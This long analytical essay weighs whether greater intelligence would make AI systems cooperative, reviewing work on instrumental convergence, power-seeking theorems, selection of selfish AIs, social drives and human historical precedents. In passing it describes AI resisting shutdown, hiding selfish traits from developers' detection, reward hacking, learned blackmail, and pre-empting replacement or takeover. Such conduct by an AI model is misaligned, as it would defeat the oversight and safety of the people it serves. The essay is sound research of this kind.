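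People and AI systems differ in strength, and each currently has advantages over the other. People own the computers and can switch a model off, while models already outperform most people at many tasks. Hendrycks thinks that returning people's favours might make sense for AIs about as capable as humans, but that far more capable ones would gain little from it. Similarly, people rarely cooperate with ravens, since ravens have little to offer them. Highly capable AIs could still have good reasons to cooperate with each other, and humans would then be excluded.

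AI systems currently depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, which is why Richards and colleagues expect mutualism. Many businesses, in turn, depend on AI. But dependence restrains an agent only if the agent wants something that requires the other party. Dependence can also end, and Hendrycks argues that mixed groups of humans and AIs will outperform groups of AIs alone only as long as the humans add something.

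AI systems meet the condition of exposure to punishment more fully than the other conditions. A forager band could mock, shun or kill a bully, but it couldn't rewrite his character. Developers can change a model's weights until it stops doing what they dislike. But this method acts only on what graders notice, so an agent that isn't hostile can still learn harmful behaviour if that behaviour earns a reward. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. It kept rescuing children until people realised that it was pushing them into the river. In a boat-racing game, an AI system scored more by circling the same three targets than it would have by finishing the race, and it kept circling while it crashed into other boats and caught fire.

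There are many rival groups, because companies and governments use AI to compete with one another. In humans, this kind of rivalry favours loyalty to one's own group, so the outcome depends on who counts as part of that group. A company's model might in effect join the company's employees against other companies and their models. Hendrycks expects AIs to treat each other as their own group, in which case the same pressure would lead them to cooperate with each other and compete with us. I don't see how intelligence alone would determine which of these happens.

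The six conditions determine when helping benefits the helper, but agents also help when it doesn't. People leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again, probably because generous feelings were useful in small camps and people still have them in cities. *AI and Evolution*, a comment on Hendrycks's paper, quotes the philosopher Richard Joyce: "The output of an adaptation need not be adaptive." An AI system could likewise keep a cooperative habit from its training after the habit had stopped being useful. This weakens Hendrycks's argument, which is mostly about whether cooperating with humans would benefit an AI. A forecast also has to account for what a model acquires in training and how long it lasts.

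### Whether reasoning could replace the conditions

An intelligent agent might not need any of these conditions if it could work out by reasoning that it ought to treat others well. The philosopher Peter Singer describes moral history as an expanding circle, in which people cared first about family and tribe, and later about other nations and races. If reasoning caused this expansion, agents that reason better might extend their concern further.

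Hendrycks replies that this argument requires three things. Moral claims must be true or false in a way that reason can discover, the true ones must be good for humans when AIs act on them, and AIs that know them must choose to follow them. Philosophers disagree about the first. On the second, Hendrycks finds risks in each of several existing moral theories. An AI that wanted to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with machines that feel more pleasure. One that followed Kant might never lie to people or kill them, yet do nothing to help them flourish. One that imagined designing a society without knowing its own place in it might not consider that it could be a human, just as people who try this rarely consider that they could be a cow.

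The third requirement seems to me the most doubtful. People often know what is right and do something else, even though they start with some concern for others. The orthogonality thesis implies that an agent could understand morality perfectly and treat it only as a fact about what humans say and do.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans may not have widened their circle of moral concern through reasoning alone. They argue that the Christian belief in the equality of souls before God helped to end slavery, and that this belief spread partly because it also motivated missionaries to go abroad. Many other things contributed to abolition, and some Christians defended slavery. But if moral progress depended on particular religions and events, another intelligent species might not have made the same progress.

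### Whether kindness is an accident of human history

Soares argued this more generally in a 2022 essay, *Niceness is unnatural*. Soares suggests that human kindness spread because it helped our ancestors form alliances and so leave more children. But a mind could get the same benefit without being kind, for example by building a record of honesty or making its thoughts easy for others to inspect.

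Even minds that did come to care about their allies could differ in how much of another's goals they adopt, how soon they lose patience, and which kinds of cheating they guard against. Power might also corrupt an unfamiliar mind in a way that nobody was watching for, even though people have learned to recognise the ways it corrupts some humans.

Soares also doubts that an AI's kindness would survive as it reflected on its own goals. A system might behave kindly only towards people it could see, notice the inconsistency, and resolve it by dropping the kindness instead of extending it to everyone. Some readers replied that an agent that already valued other people's welfare, and approved of doing so, would try to preserve that concern. This seems right if the concern is already well established, but Soares's worry is more serious if training has only partly instilled it.

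*Human Values Are Contingent* makes its most specific argument about empathy. It claims that our ancestors needed to predict one another because some companions were friends and others were about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each individual already had a similar brain to use as a model. Natural selection therefore gave our ancestors the ability to imagine themselves in another's place, and they came to feel some of what they imagined. This is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe.

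An AI system has no nerves that signal pain and doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it could reuse to understand people, so it has to learn about them from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it can become good at predicting human pain without wincing. A related page, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, adds that our ancestors were poor at deceiving one another and at tracking exactly who was related to whom. Kindness may therefore have spread beyond close relatives partly because people couldn't reliably restrict it to them. Beings that could calculate their relatedness to each neighbour might have helped only kin.

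Yudkowsky and Soares guess that empathy comes from using one's own brain to model others. This doesn't explain why people pity animals whose brains are quite unlike theirs, or why they often enjoy an enemy's suffering. Such modeling can explain how we know what others feel, but a torturer needs that knowledge too, so something else must determine whether we want others to feel better.

The contrast between humans and machines is also less clear for language models. A human child first has feelings and then uses them to understand other people. A language model learns to predict what people write, including people in pain, and developers then train the same network to speak as a helpful assistant. The model therefore uses largely the same machinery to model others and to choose its own words, though unlike a child, it learned to model others first. This removes one reason to think empathy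 is impossible in such a system, but it doesn't show that the system has any.

Others reply that kindness can't be very unnatural, because it keeps appearing in nature. Helping is certainly common in nature. Hendrycks mentions bats that regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and chains of bacteria in which about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. But bacteria, like ants, cooperate without much intelligence. These cases also aren't evidence of benevolence, which is Soares's main subject and is much harder to demonstrate in other species.

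### Social instincts as separate machinery

If something other than intelligence makes people care about one another, it might be possible to find it in the brain, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has spent several years looking for it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns during a person's lifetime and does most of what we call thinking. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that, for example, make pain unpleasant and food pleasant to a hungry person. Byrnes places the roots of compassion, friendship and spite among these drives.

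Four of them matter most in this account. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, and over time it produces pride, shame and a wish to live up to social norms. The other two are the hostile counterparts of these, which make it pleasant to think that an enemy is suffering and rewarding to provoke one. This would explain why people can use their ability to imagine another person's feelings for both kindness and cruelty.

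On this view, intelligence and kindness are separate parts of the design. A machine with a learning system like the cortex but without the social drives could be extremely capable and care about nobody. People with strong psychopathic traits offer some support for this, since they have much less compassion than others but are not much less intelligent. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another essay by Byrnes, cites supporting evidence from rodents that particular groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can produce innate social reactions. The specific circuits Byrnes proposes for sympathy and approval in humans are still a hypothesis, and upbringing clearly shapes whom people sympathise with.

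Byrnes's work also suggests a reply to Soares. Even if kindness has a peculiar history, it now exists as a mechanism in human brains, and engineers might copy the mechanism without repeating the history. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect some readers to propose recreating the history instead, using artificial tribal environments in which AI systems would learn to live together. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, competition between groups favoured altruism only together with hostility to outsiders, which is one reason for caution about that idea. Engineers who copied the mechanism directly could leave the hostility out.

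In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes still warns against copying human drives faithfully. He points out that they include status-seeking and bloodlust, and that they normally develop in a human body, at human speed and in a human culture. A drive for sympathy alone could lead a powerful AI to keep everyone permanently drugged and happy. A drive for approval might prevent this by making the AI take some pride in respecting what people want. An AI could also sympathise with the wrong things, and might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

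In the same essay, an imaginary pessimist and optimist argue over whether these drives would survive a great imbalance of power. The pessimist says that much human honesty depends on the thought of getting caught, which would fade once that became impossible. The optimist answers that people also try to live up to the standards of figures who can't catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Lee still had to take voters, colleagues and foreign governments into account. Byrnes went back and forth on the question for a long time.

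If engineers succeeded in building such drives, that would be good news, but the resulting cooperativeness, like the conscience Hall hopes for, wouldn't have arisen by default.

### What models can inherit from human text

Language models may already have a less deliberate source of human norms in their training text. To predict human writing, a model has to learn how people keep promises, apologise, bargain and judge one another. *Attractor Basins* relies on this source for its hopeful prediction, and names evidence that would count against it, such as a system that developed thoroughly alien goals despite training on human text.

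Byrnes partly agrees. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't. This is probably the best reason to expect some carry-over from humans to machines. An AI could pick up human social tendencies without a childhood or a social group of its own, because it is trained on the writing of people who had both.

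But the text also contains the rest of human behaviour. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that models absorb a record of conflict and coercion as well as of laws and contracts. They interpret threats and blackmail by language models as patterns learned from situations where one side had far more power or information. If they are right, a model could inherit norms that change with the circumstances, since people have often kept their word to equals and coerced those who couldn't resist. It could also inherit parochial altruism, and it isn't clear from human writing whether an AI belongs to the human group.

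This inheritance from human text is also different from a tendency of intelligence itself to produce cooperation. One could separate the two by comparing a less capable model trained on human text with a more capable system that had never seen any. The more capable system should cooperate more if cooperation comes from intelligence, and less if it comes from the text. Nobody has yet built a generally intelligent system without human data, so the full comparison isn't possible, but some narrow systems have learned without it. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, and nothing in that process would have taught it to be considerate.

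Whether the norms that models inherit from human text count as default cooperativeness depends partly on how "default" is defined. Developers use human text because it is plentiful and makes models capable, so models may pick up its norms without anyone having planned it. The norms still come from training, so if a company later switched to a better source of data, such as simulated tasks, its models could lose them without anyone having decided to remove them.

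Byrnes expects something like this to happen. Imitation explains how a system can do what skilled people already do, but Byrnes argues that to go far beyond them, a system must search for whatever actions achieve its goals. A system with the goal of making people happy could then drug them, and an aversion to lying could become an aversion to getting caught. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, encourages this kind of search, and developers of language models are using it more and more.

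Commenters on the essay objected that a model which starts by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it learns to pursue them more effectively. Human inventors search for results too, and most aren't ruthless. One commenter added that a very good imitation of humans would include their ability to invent things. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models must develop new science while sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks that only a process aimed at results could reliably decide which new ideas to keep, and that over the centuries this process would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

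Training for results doesn't inevitably dilute a model's norms. Humans still love their children after replacing nearly all their Stone Age knowledge, because innate drives renew that love in every generation. A model has no such drives, only weights, and further training can change any of them. Whether its norms last therefore depends on whether developers keep renewing them as they train for results.

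### Wild selection or domestication

Hendrycks thinks competition will prevent artificial agents from becoming cooperative. His argument uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, they must pass on some of their traits, and some traits must make individuals more likely to survive or be copied. AI systems meet all three, because companies build many different ones, imitate the successful ones and abandon the failures. Since new versions can appear far faster than human generations, selection could work much faster than it does in animals.

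Hendrycks expects competition between firms to favour selfish AIs. An AI told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it. The two usually behave alike, but the second can occasionally profit from an opportunity that the first must pass up. Firms that use the second kind gain an advantage, and their rivals copy them. A careful developer might build an altruistic AI and still lose the market to others who didn't. Firms would also hand over more and more decisions to AIs, because checking an AI's work takes time and money.

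In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding, the Human Progress essay's main example, meets them too. Blind selection tends to favour creatures that look after themselves, whereas guided selection favours whatever traits the breeder wants. Hendrycks sets this distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but Boudry and Friederich answer that it is crucial for predicting what AI systems will be like.

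Boudry and Friederich judge whether a system is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. Present AI systems are domesticated by that test, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. AI development also differs from wild evolution in that developers borrow ideas from rival systems, so there are no separate lines of descent, and they can replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could breed AI systems to be lethal and keep complete control of which ones it copied.

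Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition must erode safety. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. These examples show that competition and safety can go together, but the conditions were favourable. A plane crash is impossible to hide, and it kills the airline's own customers. An AI system that deceives people might do harm that its buyers never notice or that falls on others. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a far wider range of uses than planes or reactors and that engineers understand its workings less well. They reply that plant breeders also worked without understanding genes, though they mention that some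 of the resulting potatoes were poisonous.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks's case consisted of words where a formal model would have been more useful. Even a very simple one helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that selfish AI systems start as 1 percent of all systems and perform 5 percent better than obedient ones, and that firms copy systems in proportion to performance. If nobody catches any of them, selfish systems will make up 57 percent of the total after 100 rounds of copying. Now suppose that developers detect and withdraw a share *d* of the selfish systems in each round. Selfishness spreads only if

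1.05 × (1 − *d*) > 1

so developers can stop it by catching about one selfish system in 20. If selfishness improves performance by 50 percent, they have to catch one in three. Hendrycks in effect expects the advantage to be large or detection to be poor, and Boudry and Friederich expect developers to keep up.

A system that understood how people were selecting it could make detection harder by hiding the traits they were trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich call this objection close to circular, because a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. I find this unconvincing as a reply to Hendrycks, because natural selection only spreads variants that have arisen in some other way, and flawed training could produce a slightly selfish system by accident. They argue more convincingly that, for selection to produce selfish AI, selfishness would have to build up over many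 generations of systems without developers noticing and responding at any stage.

Both sides agree that if people lost control of copying, AI systems that copied themselves and competed for computing power and money could evolve a drive to survive and dominate. They would then resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. A highly intelligent system might instead plan its own successors. This would still be guided selection, but the AI would be the breeder, and its descendants would have whatever traits suited its goals.

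Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave aside instrumental convergence, so the domestication argument doesn't show that a system that seems obedient and has an ordinary goal would be harmless, even while people keep control of copying.

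## What instrumental convergence predicts, and what human evidence can change in it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a chess-playing robot that, like Bostrom's paperclip machine, could harm people without any ill will. It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) says it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Evidence about humans can't change the fact that the robot has to be on to play, but it can change how likely we think it is that a capable system would care enough about people to hold back.

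### The argument step by step

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The argument starts with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up better off. Omohundro argues that an AI system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and come to act as if it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, which scores how good each outcome is. It would also protect that function from change, because an agent that loves books would act against its current wishes if it came to love burning them.

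In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) is less sure that agents would remove every inconsistency, since an agent that nobody tries to exploit loses little by having a few. But he agrees that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to seek the same five things: survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Each of these reasons has limits. An agent with many copies may not mind losing one, an agent with reliable advisers may not need to reason better itself, and an agent with equally powerful rivals may find new resources too hard to acquire. Yet even a modest goal can create unlimited demand for resources. An agent that has made exactly 32 paperclips, as intended, could keep rechecking the count for as long as it has spare resources and no better use for them.

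To get from these ideas to a serious danger for people, one needs five premises:

1. Capable artificial agents will have final goals and choose effective means to achieve them.
2. Those goals may give people's welfare little or no weight.
3. Survival, resources and freedom from interference are useful means to most such goals.
4. The agents will want these means enough to take them at people's expense.
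5. The agents will be powerful enough to succeed.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The premise about useful means has the most mathematical support. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten.

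Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved a more general result for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They considered every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If one action leads to a region with more options than another, at least as many shuffles favour that action as favour the other. Shutdown is the extreme case, because an agent that is off has no options left. The paper also gives an example in which one move leads to a position with more power by its measure (3/4 against 2/3) but is less likely to be the best move, so the result isn't true by definition.

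Real AI systems don't choose perfectly, so a theorem about perfect choices might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to many imperfect ways of making decisions. The main requirement is that changing some setting, such as the reward used in training, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another.

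### Useful, sought, or sought at any price

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people often confuse three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals. The second, which is stronger, is that agents will therefore seek power. The danger to humanity requires a third, much stronger claim, that agents will seek so much power that people permanently lose control of their future. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he gives the example of money, which is useful for almost anything. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Theorems about which means are useful can't show that an AI system would lack such scruples.

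Thorstad also objects to counting shuffles. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland has more options than the world outside, so by the logic of the theorem most agents should want to go there. If a sensible agent would see that these states are all much the same, we can't predict much about what it will do from the number of states. This is a good objection to the counting, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's original point, because a chess robot can't play chess in Dreamland.

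The shuffles also don't describe any particular agent. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference just by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to that person's options doesn't make a crime more likely. Thorstad argues that a trained system's goals aren't a random draw either. This seems right, and it means the danger depends heavily on what training does to a system's goals.

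Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. When asked to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, the language model GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research. The answer shows that the model could identify what people would object to. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do, because a model can answer a moral question correctly and still act against that answer when a task rewards it.

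J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, granted that desires are random and still found limited support for the argument. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow concludes that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open, but not towards the other means on Bostrom's list. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. That would matter less to a system able to build new agents.

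In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence against both critics. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another position does and more. If the position is better in every direction, as it might be with more money or computing power, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even take some risk to get it. Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney accepts that the mathematics is elementary but points out that it also applies to survival and the search for information.

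However, many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose A, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants one particular outcome should choose B, where its chance of getting it is a half instead of a third. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't say which position is more powerful.

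This problem mostly disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete power, because being able to bring about nearly anything helps with nearly every goal. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts little about AI systems that have to live among equally strong rivals, and more about a system that could overpower everyone. People have rarely been able to overpower everyone else, so human experience provides the least evidence about the case where the argument is strongest.

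### Cooperation while it pays

One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer, each may have to fight or make a deal. Instrumental convergence predicts a deal whenever it serves both sides better than fighting.

Suppose two sides can divide 100 units of some resource or fight over it, with the winner taking everything. For each side, fighting is worth its chance of winning times 100, minus its losses from the fighting itself.

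| | Even contest | Lopsided contest |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's chance of winning | 50% | 99% |
| Cost of fighting to each side | 10 | 1 |
| Value of fighting to the stronger side | 40 | 98 |
| Value of fighting to the weaker side | 40 | 0 |
| What the weaker side can get in peace | 40 to 60 | 0 to 2 |

In the even contest, both sides do better under any split that gives each more than 40 than they would by fighting. In the lopsided one, peace is still possible, but the stronger side won't accept less than 98. The range of possible deals is always as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 20 in the first contest and 2 in the second. An agent clever enough to win with smaller losses would therefore leave its opponent less to gain from peace.

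An agent that didn't care about people would cooperate with them as long as they could resist it or offer it something. Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might promote human welfare while that was the best way to calculate more digits, and turn against people as soon as it wasn't. We would therefore expect a system that people can still switch off to behave well whether or not it cares about them.

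A deal also depends on whether both sides will keep it. Suppose the contest is even today, but both sides know that one of them will win 99 percent of the time next year. That side may promise to always share equally, but next year it could demand 98 out of 100. The other side can then expect at most 2 from keeping the peace, so it does better to fight now for an expected 40. Both would prefer an enforceable equal split to that fight. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain some wars between states. Handing over resources in advance solves it only if the stronger side can't take them back. The same problem could arise between people and AI systems. People might try to shut down a system before it became too strong, and a system that expected its developers to replace it might act before they did.

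Artificial agents might solve this problem in a way that humans can't. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let others verify the change. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a related idea, in which an agent adopts a desire to take revenge even when that would leave it worse off, and reveals this desire to deter attackers. But developers can't yet reliably read a language model's goals from its weights, so they couldn't verify such a change. Even if an agent always kept its promises, they would protect only the people it made them to, and those people would need enough bargaining power to get a promise.

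### What people could offer a stronger AI

The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) that a superintelligence might have good reasons not to ruin people even if it gave their welfare no weight. In the model, the superintelligence wants zinc, which people own. It trades if people can credibly punish theft. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival superintelligence's territory, it takes only a little so that they will stay. If they have nowhere to go, it taxes them rather than taking everything, because people who lose everything will produce less next year.

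Suppose that stealing everything yields 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, while taxing yields 40 every year. Let *δ* be the value the machine puts on a unit next year, compared with a unit now. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

*δ* × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

which means that *δ* must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, since a system with backups has no natural lifespan and can afford to be patient. But Thompson accepts that such a ruler might enslave people, and would feed, heal and educate them only as far as this increased what it could extract.

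Patience could also lead the machine to replace people. Suppose it could spend 300 units now on equipment that would raise its income from 40 to 60 a year, starting next year. If *δ* is 0.9, the extra income is worth 180 today, less than the equipment costs, so the machine keeps taxing people. If *δ* is 0.99, the extra income is worth 1,980, so it buys the equipment and no longer needs them.

Thompson thinks that even if the machine can't be punished and doesn't expect to deal with people again, people could refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it paid them in advance. This would work only if the machine wanted their products and had no better way to get them. For a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, Thompson suggests a bribe, but it is hard to see what people could offer if the machine already had everything it needed.

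Hall's hope that people could trade with far more capable machines rests on *comparative advantage*, the principle that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 tools or 20 sacks of grain in an hour, and a person can make one tool or one sack. To grow a sack, the machine gives up making five tools, while the person gives up making only one. If the person trades the machine a sack for three tools, each is two tools better off.

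This calculation assumes that both sides keep what they own. If the machine could put solar panels on the person's field and use the power to make 50 more tools an hour, it would gain far more by taking the field than by trading for grain. It could rent the field instead, which might make the owner rich, but only if somebody enforced property rights. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that a worker will earn enough to live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and trucks made most of them not worth feeding.

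As long as AI can't obtain chips, electricity and repairs without people, the mutual dependence that Richards and colleagues describe protects people better than comparative advantage does. Suppose that keeping AI running takes ten kinds of work, all essential. Even when machines can do nine of them, the people who do the tenth could stop the whole system. Human bargaining power could remain strong for a long time and then disappear quickly once machines can do the tenth. Long before that, though, AI might need only a few thousand people, and it could pay or threaten them without doing anything for the other eight billion.

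### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat people well. The agent might find that doing so serves its other goals, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think none of these is likely to make a highly intelligent AI system treat people well unless its designers prepare for it.

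*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which Fox argued that self-interest leads an agent to cooperate only as long as others can monitor, punish and reward it. Fox used the way people treat horses as an example.

A disposition to be kind could be more durable, and an agent might benefit from acquiring one because a good reputation attracts partners, as it does among foragers. But the agent benefits from a real disposition only if partners can tell it from a fake one, and a superintelligence would probably be better at pretending than people would be at noticing.

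People would be safest if an agent came to value them for their own sake, but an agent usually has a reason to resist such a change, because if it starts to care about something new, it will do less for what it cares about now. Cannon objects that people have competing goals and adjust them, and doubts that a mind too rigid to do so would deserve to be called superintelligent. Bostrom accepts that people change in this way, for example when they decide to have a child knowing they will come to love it. Human experience therefore shows that an intelligent agent can acquire new final goals, but not that intelligence leads it to acquire kind ones.

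### Whether moral insight would motivate a machine

Some philosophers think that intelligence and good goals are connected. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally may be linked to learning to respond to evidence in general, so it would be hard to remove the first ability without damaging the second.

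Dung (2024) replies in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that understanding morality is different from caring about it, a distinction that underlies the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips has no reason to use its moral understanding to change what it wants.

*Moral internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65 percent towards the view that there are objective moral truths. If both views are correct and the truths are knowable, a superintelligence would seem bound to be moral. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists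 would conclude that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong, so internalism could be true without making the machine safe.

Human examples don't settle whether intelligence brings moral insight. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their jobs, so their departure is weak evidence of such insight. Two Nobel Prize-winning physicists, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

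Dung has a harder time explaining why people reflect on their final goals and change them, if a superintelligence wouldn't. One suggestion is that people's real final goals are basic drives, such as hunger, which don't change when people reflect on them. This isn't very convincing, since some people starve themselves for a cause. Dung's better answer is that engineers can train a system to be very good at almost any video game by choosing which score to reward, so its goal and its ability are separate. Dung leaves open whether this would still work for a system with a wide range of complex abilities.

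### How people have treated those they could overpower

Thorstad observes that very few people try to rule the world, partly because they wouldn't enjoy it. But hardly anyone has had a realistic chance, and many rulers with absolute power at home have tried to conquer their neighbours. How people have treated someone or something much weaker is better evidence of how much restraint to expect from a powerful agent.

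When people settled New Zealand about 700 years ago, nine species of moa lived there, large flightless birds that humans had never hunted. The settlers killed them for food, not out of hostility. All nine species died out within about two centuries, although the settlers probably numbered no more than a few thousand. Most of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas also died out after people arrived, though researchers disagree about how much of this climate change caused.

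Animals useful to humans have had a very different history. Livestock now make up about 60 percent of the mass of all mammals on Earth, and wild mammals about 4 percent. But farmers have bred and kept livestock for what they produce, often in conditions like those of battery hens.

Conquerors have sometimes spared people for much the same reason as Thompson's superintelligence. After the Mongols invaded northern China in the thirteenth century, some of them reportedly wanted to get rid of the farmers and turn the land into pasture. According to Chinese histories, the adviser Yelü Chucai listed how much silver, silk and grain the farmers could provide, and persuaded the ruler, Ögedei, to tax them instead. The Mongols had no other way to get so much silk and grain, so this argument might not have worked on a ruler with machines that could produce both.

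People with less to offer have fared worse. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a long-standing law against killing. When about 900 Māori invaded in 1835, the Moriori decided to keep the law and offer to share the islands. The invaders killed some 200 to 300 of them and enslaved most of the survivors.

The abolition of slavery is stronger evidence that powerful people can restrain themselves at great cost. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, while the trade was still profitable, and its navy then spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trades. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. Self-interest doesn't easily explain such a sacrifice. But enslaved people had some power of their own. Those in Haiti had won their freedom by force in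 1804, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 hastened the end of slavery in the British colonies. When Parliament abolished slavery, it paid the £20 million in compensation to the slave owners.

Whales, unlike enslaved people, could do almost nothing to make their hunters stop. Most countries gave up commercial whaling by the late 1980s, partly out of concern for the animals. But whalers had already killed nearly three million whales that century, few were left to catch, and cheaper products had replaced whale oil. People show less restraint when they would have to give up more. They still kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, though Cannon cites the growing influence of the animal rights movement as a reason for hope.

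If restraint depends mainly on how much one gives up by it, a very powerful AI system might find it easier than people do. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could use the rest would lose very little by leaving Earth alone. Yudkowsky replied to this argument in 2024 that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is an equally small share of his wealth. That is a good reply if the system is completely indifferent to people. But many rich people give much more than $77 to causes they care about only a little, so a system with even slight concern for people might spare them. It would have much more to lose by sparing them at first, when it had only Earth's resources and people could still interfere.

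### Which premises human evidence can change

An agent that can take something from people will gain by doing so if

gain > punishment + lost trade + *w* × harm

where *w* is the weight it gives to harming them. As it becomes more powerful and less dependent on people, punishment and lost trade shrink towards zero. Only *w* then restrains it. Human evidence is mostly evidence about *w*.

| Premise | Can human evidence change it? | Relevant evidence |
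|---|---|---|
| Agents will pursue final goals effectively | Somewhat | People are intelligent but seldom pursue one goal at any cost |
| Their goals may give people little weight | Yes, if AI systems acquire goals in similar ways | How evolution, upbringing and culture produce concern for others |
| Survival, resources and freedom from interference are useful for most goals | No | It depends on which means work for a given goal |
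| Agents will take these at people's expense | Yes | Extinctions, conquest, abolition and conservation |
| Agents will be powerful enough to succeed | Hardly at all | Human conquests can't show how large an AI system's advantage would be |

The human record can't change how useful power is for a given goal. Whether human societies had all been gentle or all been brutal, the chess robot would still need to be on to play chess, and a robot that cared enough about people would still let them switch it off. But the record can show which goals tend to develop under particular conditions and how often concern for others outweighs the benefits of taking what they have.

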